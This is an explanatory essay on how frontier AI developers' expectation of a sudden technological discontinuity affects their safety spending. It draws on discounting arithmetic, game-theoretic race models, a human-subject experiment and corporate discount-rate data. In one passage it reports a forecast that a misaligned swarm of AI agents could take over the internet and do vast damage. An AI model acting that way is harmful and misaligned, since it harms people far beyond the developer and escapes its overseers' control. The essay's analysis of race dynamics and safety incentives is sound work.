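# How firms' expectation of disruptive discontinuity shapes their spending on safety

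## The claim, and what a shorter horizon does to a safety budget

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which all fund safety work. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities, monitor them in use, and study how to keep more capable successors under control. Some leaders of these companies expect a discontinuity, meaning a sudden change in technology after which a firm's present products and market position may be worth little. The usual candidate is the automation of AI research, in which AI systems build their own successors. People who expect a discontinuity often also believe that the contest is winner-take-most, meaning that the first firm to succeed gets most of the total gains.

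The claim is that firms that expect a disruptive discontinuity spend less on safety and reliability work that is slow to produce benefits. A developer that expects the whole industry to change within two years may see little point in an eight-year research programme, much as a shopkeeper who expects to lose the lease within two years will not pay for a roof built to last thirty.

Safety spending here covers money, staff time, computing power and accepted delay, so long as the firm devotes them to preventing harm or failure. A month's wait before a launch, for example, loses a developer sales but doesn't appear in any safety budget. Long-horizon safety work, such as basic research, becomes useful only years after it starts, while short-horizon work, such as testing and monitoring current models, is useful within months. The same expectation can raise spending on one and lower it on the other,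 as simple arithmetic shows.

### How the chance of a discontinuity enters the sums

A firm deciding on an investment marks down future returns at a yearly rate called its discount rate, or required return. At a rate of 10%, a payment of 110 due in a year counts as 100 today. Textbooks derive the discount rate from the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require for funding the firm, but in practice the two can diverge.

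The hazard rate, h, is the chance that the discontinuity comes in a given year if it has not come yet. Differences in h compound over time. The firm has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without a discontinuity if h is 5%, but only a 6% chance if h is 25%.

Now take a return X that arrives in year n, and only if the discontinuity has not come by then. With a discount rate r, its value today is

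X × [(1 − h) / (1 + r)]ⁿ

The term (1 + r) is ordinary discounting and (1 − h) is the chance of surviving each year. Both are raised to the power n, so the firm values the return exactly as if no discontinuity were possible and its discount rate were (r + h) / (1 − h). With r at 10%, that rate is 15.8% when h is 5% and 46.7% when h is 25%. For small h it is close to r + h, and in continuous time it is exactly r + h. An expected discontinuity therefore works like an addition to the discount rate. A manager who demands a two-year payback on every investment is doing something similar, even without thinking about hazard rates.

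### Three projects

Consider three projects, each of which costs 1 today, at a firm with a discount rate of 10%.

Project A is slow reliability work. It returns 4 in year 8 if the business survives in its present form, because customers will by then pay more for a product that rarely fails. Project B is a safeguard that takes one year to build, such as a monitoring system. It prevents a loss of 3 when the discontinuity comes. Project C offers the same protection as B but depends on basic research and takes eight years.

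B protects from year 2 onwards, because a discontinuity in year 1 arrives before B is ready, and C protects from year 9. The chance that the discontinuity comes in year t is h(1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹, since it must first fail to come for t − 1 years. The formulas below multiply that chance by the avoided loss of 3, discount by (1 + r)ᵗ and add up all the years in which the protection is in place, where q stands for (1 − h) / (1 + r).

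| Project | When it pays | Value today | h = 5% | h = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow reliability work | Year 8, if no discontinuity by then | 4 × q⁸ | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| B: quick safeguard | At a discontinuity in year 2 or later | 3h / (r + h) × q | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| C: slow safeguard | At a discontinuity in year 9 or later | 3h / (r + h) × q⁸ | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The firm should fund a project when its value exceeds its cost of 1. It therefore funds A but not B at a hazard rate of 5%, and B but not A at 25%. An outsider who saw only the cancelled reliability programme would report that the firm had cut safety spending, while one who saw only the new monitoring team would report that spending had risen.

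In the formulas for B and C, the fraction 3h / (r + h) is what the protection would be worth if it were ready today. It rises from 1.00 to 2.14 as h goes from 5% to 25%, because protection is worth more when the accident is likelier and nearer. The power of q reduces that value to account for the wait until the protection is ready. B loses little of its value during its one-year wait, but C loses nearly all of its value over eight years.

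C is not worth its price to this firm at any hazard rate, since its value peaks at about 0.32. If the discontinuity threatened a loss of 10 instead of 3, C would be worth 1.03 at a hazard rate of 5%, barely enough for the firm to fund it, but only 0.33 at 25%, which is too little. B is worth more than 1 only at hazard rates between about 6% and 57%, and its value is highest near 23%. Above that range, the discontinuity will probably arrive while the engineers are still building.

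The result for A depends heavily on the assumption that the return is lost once the discontinuity comes. If half of the return survives instead, because the research also applies to whatever comes next, A is worth 1.03 at a hazard rate of 25% and the firm keeps it. The case for long-horizon safety research also depends on how much carries over. Even on a short horizon, someone has reason to fund it if they think today's findings will apply to the systems that matter, but not if they think those systems will be too different.

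Expecting a discontinuity can raise or lower a firm's safety spending, depending on when the safety work is ready and how much of the loss the firm bears. At a hazard rate of 25%, B is worth 1.46 to a firm that bears the whole loss of 3. If the firm bears half the loss, B is worth 0.73 and the firm does not fund it.

### Three causes that look alike from outside

Suppose a frontier developer closes a team that did basic safety research. A short horizon could explain the decision, but so could fear of losing a race, or the fact that the harm the team worked to prevent would fall mostly on other people. Distinguishing these explanations is useful in practice because each calls for a different remedy.

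A firm with a short horizon doubts that it will last in its present form long enough to collect the return on slow work. This can happen even if the firm has no rivals and bears the full cost of any harm. The sign of a short horizon is that the firm cuts slow work of all kinds, including commercial projects, while maintaining or increasing quick safety work.

Fear of losing a race raises the cost of a safeguard, because the staff and computing power that go into it do not go into the next model. If winning is worth 50 to the firm, and building B lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point, the true cost of B is 1.5, which exceeds its value of 1.46 even at a hazard rate of 25%. This pressure applies to anything that delays a release, quick tests as much as slow research, and it eases if rivals have to accept the same delay. The example leaves out how rivals react to one another, which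 race models cover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of a race to the bottom spurred by commercial incentives, and argued that developers who slowed down together would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Economists use the term externality for harm that falls on others and that the firm causing it does not pay for. Amodei's essay worries that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, most of which would fall on people outside the firm. In the project B example, suppose the total harm is 30, of which the firm bears 3. At a hazard rate of 5%, the project is then worth 8.6 to everyone together but only 0.86 to the firm, which declines it. A longer horizon would not change that decision,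 but liability for the damage might.

Externalities can shrink without any law if customers pay for safety. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, observed that many of Anthropic's measures against catastrophic risk also made its models more reliable and controllable, which helped it win business from large companies. Such a firm has a reason to fund some safety work out of near-term sales, regardless of what it expects over the next decade.

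The short horizon and the race are the hardest pair to separate because one belief can contribute to both. Someone who thinks that automated AI research will arrive in two years, and that the leader will then stay ahead permanently, has reason to discount slow projects and to fear every week of delay.

### Three tests for each case

A cut in safety spending counts as evidence for the claim only if it passes three tests.

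1. Did the firm hold the expectation? The people who made the decision must have believed in a coming discontinuity at the time. Internal documents and costly commitments are better evidence of this than speeches.
2. Did its safety spending change? Long-horizon and short-horizon work need separate counts, because a shift from one to the other can leave the total untouched. A budget can also grow in dollars while it shrinks as a share of the firm.
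3. Does something else explain the change? The race and the externality are the standing alternatives. Duller ones deserve a look as well, such as a shortage of cash, a quarrel among staff, or a sincere change of mind about which research works.

The evidence on whether frontier developers expect a disruptive discontinuity is plentiful but uneven, and much of it consists of public statements by their leaders.

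### What leaders said in 2026 about timing

Amodei returned to the subject all year. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his view that powerful AI, meaning systems more skilled than the most capable humans, might be one or two years away but could take longer. Kahn, writing in *Fortune*, gave the essay's forecast as human-level AI within two years, without mentioning that it could take longer.

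In a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said he was 95% to 99% confident of getting what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this was likely if the scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve with more computing power, held for only another year or two. By September he was saying that the automation of AI research had begun. He wrote in his essay on pacing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors.

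Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) during the year. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, in April he called AGI very likely within five years, in June he gave three to five years, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was two to three years off. Tasneem Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, cautioned that other outlets had quoted different figures from earlier in the year, some longer, so exactly how his forecast changed is in dispute.

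These statements can be converted roughly into hazard rates for comparison with the example. Amodei's even chance within three years corresponds to a constant h of about 21%, and his 95% within ten years to about 26%. Both are near the example's higher value. If the middle of Hassabis's range is when he thinks the chance reaches 50%, his h rose from about 16% in June to 24% in October.

These conversions assume that the leaders were forecasting a discontinuity, which is doubtful. AGI and a country of geniuses are levels of ability, while a discontinuity, in the sense that matters for a budget, is an event that makes a firm's present position worthless. It could come well after either level is reached, or never. In June, Hassabis described a transformation ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast, which he explained as a century of change in a decade. That change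 would be spread over ten years, which is a long time in a research budget.

An early date also does not imply a winner-take-most market. Amodei told Patel that he did not expect a monopoly. He compared AI to cloud computing, where entry takes so much money and skill that three or four suppliers share the market, and he thought AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He allowed for one exception. If AI models learn to produce AI models, that ability could spread through the whole economy, and the resulting discontinuity would leave no firm with a protected position.

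### Why forecasts are weak evidence of what guides budgets

Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if Amodei really expected a "country of geniuses" within one to three years.

Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology and much less sure about the revenue, which might lag by one year, two, or conceivably five. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a developer must order capacity before it knows what it will earn. Anthropic's annualised revenue stood at about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A firm that bought $1 trillion of computing power a year on that forecast and then took in $800 billion would go bankrupt. "If you're off by only a year, you destroy yourselves," he told Patel. Anthropic therefore bought enough to do well if growth was strong,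 and accepted that it would miss some of the gains if growth was stronger still.

On this account, the firm's plans assume a different hazard rate from its leader's forecast. Amodei forecasts what he thinks is likely, but budgets so that the company survives if the discontinuity comes late. Kahn noted that Anthropic had also told its investors it was on track to break even by the end of 2028, which presumes that it will still be operating as an ordinary business then. This counts somewhat against the claim, because a firm that plans for a late discontinuity has reason to keep funding work that pays off in that case. However, caution about buying computing power is only weak evidence of how the firm will budget for safety, because computing power is a large enough purchase to bankrupt the company and a safety team is not.

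Forecasters also write for an audience. Kahn called the January essay as much a marketing message as a call to action. He pointed out that its remedies match what Anthropic already sells, though he did not accuse Amodei of insincerity. In June, Amodei used his forecast to try to persuade legislators that they were moving too slowly.

The forecasts have held up fairly well, which makes it more likely that the people who make them believe them. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly every group had expected too little. The main exception was company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Still, a planner who relied on their forecasts could have been wrong by a year, and Amodei says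 an error of that size would ruin a buyer of computing power.

A firm's conduct can also differ from its public statements. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly in November as it had the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. His September plan partly reconciles the two, because the only step it commits Anthropic to taking alone is letting outside evaluators work inside the company, while its limits on speed depend on rivals and governments joining in. A chief executive can believe that the discontinuity is near, want everyone to slow down, and speed up in the meantime because nobody else has stopped.

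## What models of a race between AI firms predict

Race models are mathematical models in which rivals divide resources between speed and safety. Game theorists use them to work out what a firm does when it would like everyone to slow down but can decide only for itself. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can do better by changing only its own.

### A race between two firms

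The following example is an illustration, simpler than any of the published models. Two firms each have one unit of resources. Firm 1 puts a share x₁ into speed and the rest into safety, and firm 2 does the same with x₂. Firm 1 wins with probability x₁ / (x₁ + x₂). The winner's AI avoids a catastrophe with probability one minus the winner's speed share. If it does, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets a fraction b of that. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. On average, firm 1 can expect

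U₁ = [x₁(1 − x₁) + b × x₂(1 − x₂)] / (x₁ + x₂)

The first term in the square brackets covers the case in which firm 1 wins, and the second the case in which it loses. Firm 1 adds speed until a little more no longer pays, which happens where the derivative of U₁ with respect to x₁ is zero:

(1 − 2x₁)(x₁ + x₂) = x₁(1 − x₁) + b × x₂(1 − x₂)

The firms are identical, so in equilibrium both choose the same x. Dividing by x leaves 2(1 − 2x) = (1 + b)(1 − x), which gives

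x = (1 − b) / (3 − b)

If the loser gets half the prize, each firm puts 20% of its resources into speed and 80% into safety. If the loser gets nothing, the safety share falls to 67% and the chance of catastrophe rises from 20% to 33%. Neither firm gains from the extra speed, because each still wins half the time. Both would do better if they agreed to put only 5% into speed, but each would then be tempted to put in slightly more than its rival.

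This example doesn't specify when the change will happen. The safety share falls because the loser gets less, which reflects the expectation that the winner will take most of the market. A firm that expected an abrupt change next year could still have little reason to race if it thought several suppliers would share the market afterwards, which is what Amodei told Patel he expected.

A windfall clause, a firm's promise to share any extreme profits it makes, is an attempt to raise b. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from the same spiral, in which each firm cuts back on safety to improve its chance of winning and so encourages its competitors to do the same.

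### More firms, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses market structure most directly. In the model, firms believe that being first to AGI is enormously valuable, but also that unsafe development could end in a catastrophe for everyone, called "doom". Each firm must divide scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom.

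The model's first result is that when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part of the total into speed, and doom becomes more likely once AGI arrives. Extending the two-firm example to n equal firms gives a similar result. If the losers get nothing, the speed share is (n − 1) / (2n − 1), so the safety share falls from 67% with two firms to 60% with three and 53% with ten. The safety share falls because a firm with more rivals has more to gain from speed. One of two equal firms already wins half the time and can gain only the other half, while one of ten can gain nine tenths of the prize.

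The second result is a critical number of firms above which the risk is so high that even the winner can expect a loss, yet the firms race anyway. With fewer firms, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. An example with invented numbers shows how racing at an expected loss can be rational. Suppose the present state of affairs is worth 0 to a firm, winning safely is worth 10, losing to a rival who wins safely is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −30 to every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins, winning is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. A firm that stands aside while its rival wins gets 0.7 × (−10) − 0.3 × 30 = −16. Each firm would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather win than let a rival build it.

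UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggests that this explains why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in going faster. Common rules would relieve them of the pressure to keep pace. But the same behaviour would also fit a leader who exaggerates the danger for effect, and the model can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

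In this model, more money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because developers can do more safety work while also moving faster, but more dangerous if the number is above it. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry, where Dziuda would prefer to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

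### When the prize is near

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) varies the time to the prize directly, which makes its model the closest of the race models to the claim about discontinuity. The model is evolutionary, meaning that players copy whichever strategies have earned more, with some errors, rather than calculating an equilibrium. It is used to study which strategies spread through the population.

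A race consists of W development steps. Each step brings a small benefit, and the first player to finish takes a large prize. Safe players pay a cost at every step and move at speed 1. Unsafe players skip the cost and move at a higher speed s, but they may suffer a disaster that wipes out their earnings. The chance of disaster is p for a player who is always unsafe, and half that for one who is unsafe half the time. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional players start safe and then copy the opponent's last move.

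When W is small, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way, and two thresholds follow. Two safe players share the prize after W rounds. Two unsafe players share it after W/s rounds but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so they earn s(1 − p) times as much per round as safe players. Safety is therefore better for everyone when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% if unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones.

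That isn't enough for safe play to spread, because safe and unsafe players also meet each other. An unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one, while two players of the same type split it. In an evenly mixed population, unsafe players therefore win three times as much as safe ones, before accounting for speed and disasters, and the threshold for safe play to win out rises to 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe play takes over even though everyone would be better off if all played safe. Adding more teams widens that range, since one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

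In simulations of a 100-step race with a 75% risk of disaster, always-unsafe players made up 81% of the population. When the race lasted a million steps at the same risk, they made up between 13% and 20% in the two cases reported. In a long race, the many small benefits matter more than the prize, and a conditional player who loses one round to an unsafe opponent can respond in the next. In a short race, the conditional player can't make up the unsafe player's early lead. Conditional players do especially well when outsiders find it hard to detect unsafe work.

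The prize is 10,000 in both races, or 100 per step in the short race and 0.01 in the long one, compared with an ordinary benefit of 4. "Near" therefore means that the prize far exceeds ordinary income. The model gives no reason to expect the same result if the discontinuity were close but the prize modest.

In this model, unlike most of the others, the disaster is a personal setback for the unsafe player, as the later paper *To regulate or not* (2019) makes explicit. Players cut corners even though they bear the harm themselves, so the corner-cutting does not depend on an externality.

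Han and colleagues concluded that advertising AGI as imminent might speed up the race and reduce safety precautions. If so, the forecasts that chief executives made through 2026 would themselves have done harm. But the model supports that conclusion only weakly, because nobody in it holds a belief about W that an announcement could change. Its strategies also spread through repeated imitation, whereas firms would go through such a discontinuity only once.

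### How much a small lead is worth, and who knows about it

Races differ in how much the loser gets and in how decisive they are, meaning how surely a small lead turns into victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Skipping a safety test improves a firm's chances only a little if luck mostly decides the winner, but much more if the slightest lead does.

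*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that choose how much of their computing power to put into research during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, they put in 50%, get through the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. A lab one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are tied. Halving decisiveness, which sets how much a lead raises that chance, cuts research to 8% of computing power and the risk to 49%. Doubling it raises research to 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk to 81%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

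Knowing more about each other's progress can lead rival firms to take either more or less risk. A 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached the surprising conclusion that sufficiently hostile competitors take more risk the more they know about one another. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the 2024 paper, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) traced that result to the older model's extreme assumption that the better-performing firm is certain to win, however small its lead. Under that assumption, two firms that learn they are level have a strong incentive to cut safety.

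When the race is less decisive, a second effect dominates. Firms often discover that they are far apart and then compete less, because cutting corners on safety would barely change who wins. Publishing capabilities therefore makes such a race safer on balance. The draft also considers the case where the losers' systems, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because losers tend to be laggards who cut corners and partly because each firm relies on the others' precautions.

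How much a frontier developer spends on safety therefore depends on how close the race is as well as on the prize. A firm with a two-year lead could expect a discontinuity that gives the winner most of the gains and still spend freely on safety.

### Pre-emption and the value of waiting

In standard economic theory, waiting has value when a firm can't undo an investment and doesn't know whether it will succeed, because the firm may learn something that saves it from a mistake. The more uncertain the outcome and the worse the possible failure, the longer it should wait.

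A rival can remove the value of waiting, because a firm that waits may lose its chance to move first. Economists call moving early to forestall a rival pre-emption. Uncertainty sometimes outweighs this threat, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) cites a 2002 model by Weeds in which both firms hold back, like marathon runners who pace one another and delay the sprint.

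Tan argues that a shared catastrophe removes this restraint. In the earlier models, a failed investment hurts the firm that made it, but a catastrophe from AGI would harm the firm that waited just as much, so the loss cancels out when a firm compares being first with being second. In the invented payoffs above, at a 30% risk, being first is worth −2 and being second −16, a difference of 14. If the loss from a catastrophe is 300 instead of 30, the two values become −83 and −97, and the difference is still 14. A worse catastrophe therefore lowers every firm's expected payoff but gives none of them a reason to leave the race. Tan calls the range of conditions in which firms deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the potential catastrophe grows.

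The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the risk is the same whether or not the firm waits. If the rival is a year behind, and safety research during that year would cut the risk from 30% to 10%, waiting can be the better choice. With a catastrophe that has a payoff of −300, a firm that deploys at once still has an expected payoff of −83, while one that waits and loses the race gets 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1 × 300 = −39. The firm does better by waiting, even though it comes second. Whether the size of the catastrophe deters a firm therefore depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, which safety researchers dispute.

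Pressure to launch before a rival most affects how long a firm will delay a launch for safety. A firm in such a race could keep all its safety researchers and still launch before they finish their work. Tan proposes private liability and sharing the prize as remedies. Liability works because it falls only on the firm that deploys, so it doesn't cancel out when a firm compares launching first with letting a rival do so. Tan thinks a smaller accident that served as a warning would not slow the race, because the prize would still be there afterwards.

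Tan also stresses that the cancellation holds however patient the players are. This distinguishes it from an effect that Growiec and Prettner described in 2025. According to Tan's summary, they found that a growing existential risk makes people discount the future more heavily and invest less in reducing the risk, much as a higher hazard rate reduces the value of slow projects.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

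People who think a pause is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. The alternative is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag. In a stag hunt, each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, so an agreement can last once each trusts the other to keep it.

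*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race changes from one kind of game to another as the risk of catastrophe rises. It illustrates the change with invented payoffs, in which each firm has an even chance of winning if both build.

| Choices | Firm's payoff at a 10% risk | Firm's payoff at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Firm builds, rival pauses | 6 | −2 |
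| Both build | −3 | −9 |
| Firm pauses, rival builds | −12 | −16 |

At a 10% risk, the firm should build whatever its rival does, because building yields 6 rather than 0 if the rival pauses and −3 rather than −12 if the rival builds. At 30%, it should still build if its rival builds, but if the rival pauses it should pause too, because pausing yields 0 and building yields −2. The firm's best response to a pause changes when the expected payoff from building alone is zero. This happens at a risk of W / (W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss in a catastrophe, which is 25% here. On these payoffs, the firms that race above Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical number would be in a stag hunt.

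The formula doesn't include the loser's payoff. Fear of what a victorious rival would do therefore can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, although it increases the harm a firm expects from misplaced trust. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to make the race a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. Several heads of AI companies have publicly put the risk in or above that range, so by their own estimates a lasting agreement should be possible.

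A commenter on the essay disputed the ratio, pointing out that the gain from winning could be as large as the loss from doom, depending on what one thinks happens otherwise. An individual leader may also hope that superintelligence arrives in time to prevent their own death from old age, which gives them a personal reason not to delay. Both points raise W, which raises the risk at which cooperation becomes stable. The two sides may also estimate the risk differently. If one puts it at 30% and the other at 5%, the second still gains by building while the first pauses.

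A more practical reply is that players in a stag hunt can still fail to cooperate. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at a 30% risk, so a firm that believes its rival is racing should race too. The essay quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called hopes of an international safety treaty "fanciful". Even the essay describes verification and assurance as the hard part. Tan answers that cooperation may be stable before a race starts, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in a 2025 model, but that in a race already under way each player expects the other to accelerate.

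*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the prisoner's dilemma differently, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the table, a firm takes its rival's choice as given. But if building provokes the rival to build, the firm is choosing between payoffs of 0 and −3, even at a 10% risk.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other over time, choosing at every moment how fast to advance. Safety research moves forward at a fixed speed, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible whenever the leader is ahead of it. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and "pacing", in which the firms advance no faster than safety research allows, are equilibria. At high risk, pacing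 is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

In one example, the disaster rate is 0.9, within the range from 0.5 to 1 where both outcomes are possible. The leader slows down to let its rival catch up, after which both could proceed safely. If the rival races throughout, the leader gets a payoff about 1.5% lower than if it had raced immediately. This loss is small, but it is enough to keep a firm racing if it expects its rival not to reciprocate.

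In this model, a higher discount rate shrinks the range in which pacing is an equilibrium, provided that the risk grows as the leader gets further ahead of safety. Impatient firms give less weight to those later dangers. Expecting a discontinuity from outside shortens firms' horizons and works like a higher discount rate, so it also shrinks this range. Expecting a disaster that the firms themselves can prevent instead favours pacing.

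Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its internal models can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and his co-authors instead saw a danger in openness. The conclusions differ because firms in their model choose only once and can't punish a rival that breaks an agreement.

Most of a safety budget goes to smaller decisions than whether to build superintelligence, such as how long to test a model. Two extra weeks of testing lower the chance of catastrophe only slightly but are certain to lose the firm sales. Firms in a stag hunt over superintelligence may therefore still be in a prisoner's dilemma over the length of a test.

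### The assumption that safety slows a firm down

Nearly all these models assume that speed and safety compete for the same resources, or at least that safe work is slower. In the two-firm example, every unit spent on speed is by definition a unit not spent on safety, so a fiercer race can only reduce safety spending. The assumption is most plausible when safety work delays a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a firm that postpones a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

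The assumption is weaker for other kinds of safety spending. A frontier developer also uses computing power to serve customers, and it can divert some of that to research. Gan holds safety at 5% of computing power, so faster research takes capacity from customers and never shrinks the safety budget. The race is still dangerous because it leaves fewer months to build up safety knowledge. If the labs adopted the common limit on research that best served their joint interest, the takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would be 6% instead of 75%.

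When Gan forced every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs also increased research from 50% to 75%, and the risk fell only to 53.6%. A firm can therefore devote a much larger share to safety and still race hard. If the labs could choose their safety share freely, they would raise it by taking computing power from serving customers, because Gan's objective gives no weight to customer revenue. That is unrealistic for firms that depend on sales, but it shows how much the prediction of lower safety spending depends on where the extra resources for speed come from.

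RAND, an American research institute, suggests that managing risk well may also give a firm a competitive advantage where damaging AI incidents are common. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but too little in forward-looking research on catastrophic risks. Short-horizon work would then be well funded and long-horizon work neglected, the same pattern that a short horizon produces. The paper cites reports of firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those tests are short-horizon work, however, so the reports are better evidence that firms are racing for time than that they are neglecting research.

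Gan's model also allows a rough comparison of labs' motives for speed. A lab accepts another month only if the delay reduces risk enough. In the baseline, ordinary impatience accounts for 3% of the required reduction, the risk that falls on other labs for 6%, and the contest for the prize for 91%. These shares follow largely from the model's inputs, so they are not strong evidence that racing matters far more than a short horizon. Gan assumed a discount rate of only 3% a year, then set the decisiveness of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed.

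An observer cannot tell from the labs' speed alone whether they are racing one another or simply expect to have little time. If each lab also saw a 25% chance each year that an outsider would make its prize worthless, its discount rate would rise from 0.25% to about 2.65% a month. Because each of the three labs counts only a third of the risk it adds, the weight of its impatience triples to 7.9%, close to the 8.3% that the baseline requires. Even labs that followed a common rule would then hurry and accept a risk of roughly a third.

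### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them to play a race for money, with each player acting as a company. In every round a player chose safe development, which moved the company one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid 1.4 units more whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development risked losing everything. For a player who always chose unsafe development, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

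The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% played no more safely than those facing 60%, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Players in every group often played unsafely.

The findings in the title come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing those results. Players tended to copy their rivals. Among players who had just played safe and were level in the race, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe move, but this result was only just statistically significant, and was not significant when the analysis left out the first round. Among players who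 had just played unsafe against a safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly higher odds of playing unsafe again.

Participants copied one another, as the conditional players in the evolutionary model do, which supports the idea that one firm's shortcut leads to the next. Their failure to respond to a 90% risk is harder to reconcile with models in which firms weigh the odds correctly. Paid volunteers in a game of about nine rounds may not resemble the board of an AI company. The experiment also did not test the effect of a near prize, because the expected length of the race was the same for everyone.

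## Company discount rates, threatened firms and workplace injuries

Unlike volunteers in a game, established companies have budgets to defend and shareholders to answer to, and economists have decades of data on them. An expected discontinuity would reduce safety spending in such a company only if managers discounted future returns more heavily or forecast smaller ones, invested less as a result, and included safety work in the cuts. Different researchers have studied each step, mostly in American firms.

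### How companies set their discount rates

Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, studied conference calls to find out what discount rates firms use in practice. On these calls, managers of listed companies regularly answer questions from analysts and investors. Gormsen and Huber searched about 400,000 transcripts from 2002 to 2021 for terms such as "hurdle rate", and research assistants then read 74,000 paragraphs over about two and a half years. They recorded a discount rate only if a manager gave it as the minimum return that the firm required. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9% to 9.5% and its required return at 15%. Managers have some reason to be accurate, since analysts can compare the figures with later decisions and shareholders can use the transcripts in lawsuits.

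The firms' average discount rate was 15.7%, while their own estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4%. Much of this gap arises because many firms leave head-office costs out of a project's forecast and demand a higher return to make up for it. Among firms that clearly counted all such costs, the average discount rate was 11.5%, which leaves a gap of about three percentage points.

That gap matters for projects that take years to pay off. Project A, the reliability programme that returns 4 in year 8, is worth 2.10 at a discount rate of 8.4% but only 1.67 at 11.5%, even if no discontinuity is possible. A typical large company therefore values such a project at about a fifth less than it would if it used its own cost of capital. A hazard rate of 2.8% a year would reduce the value by the same amount.

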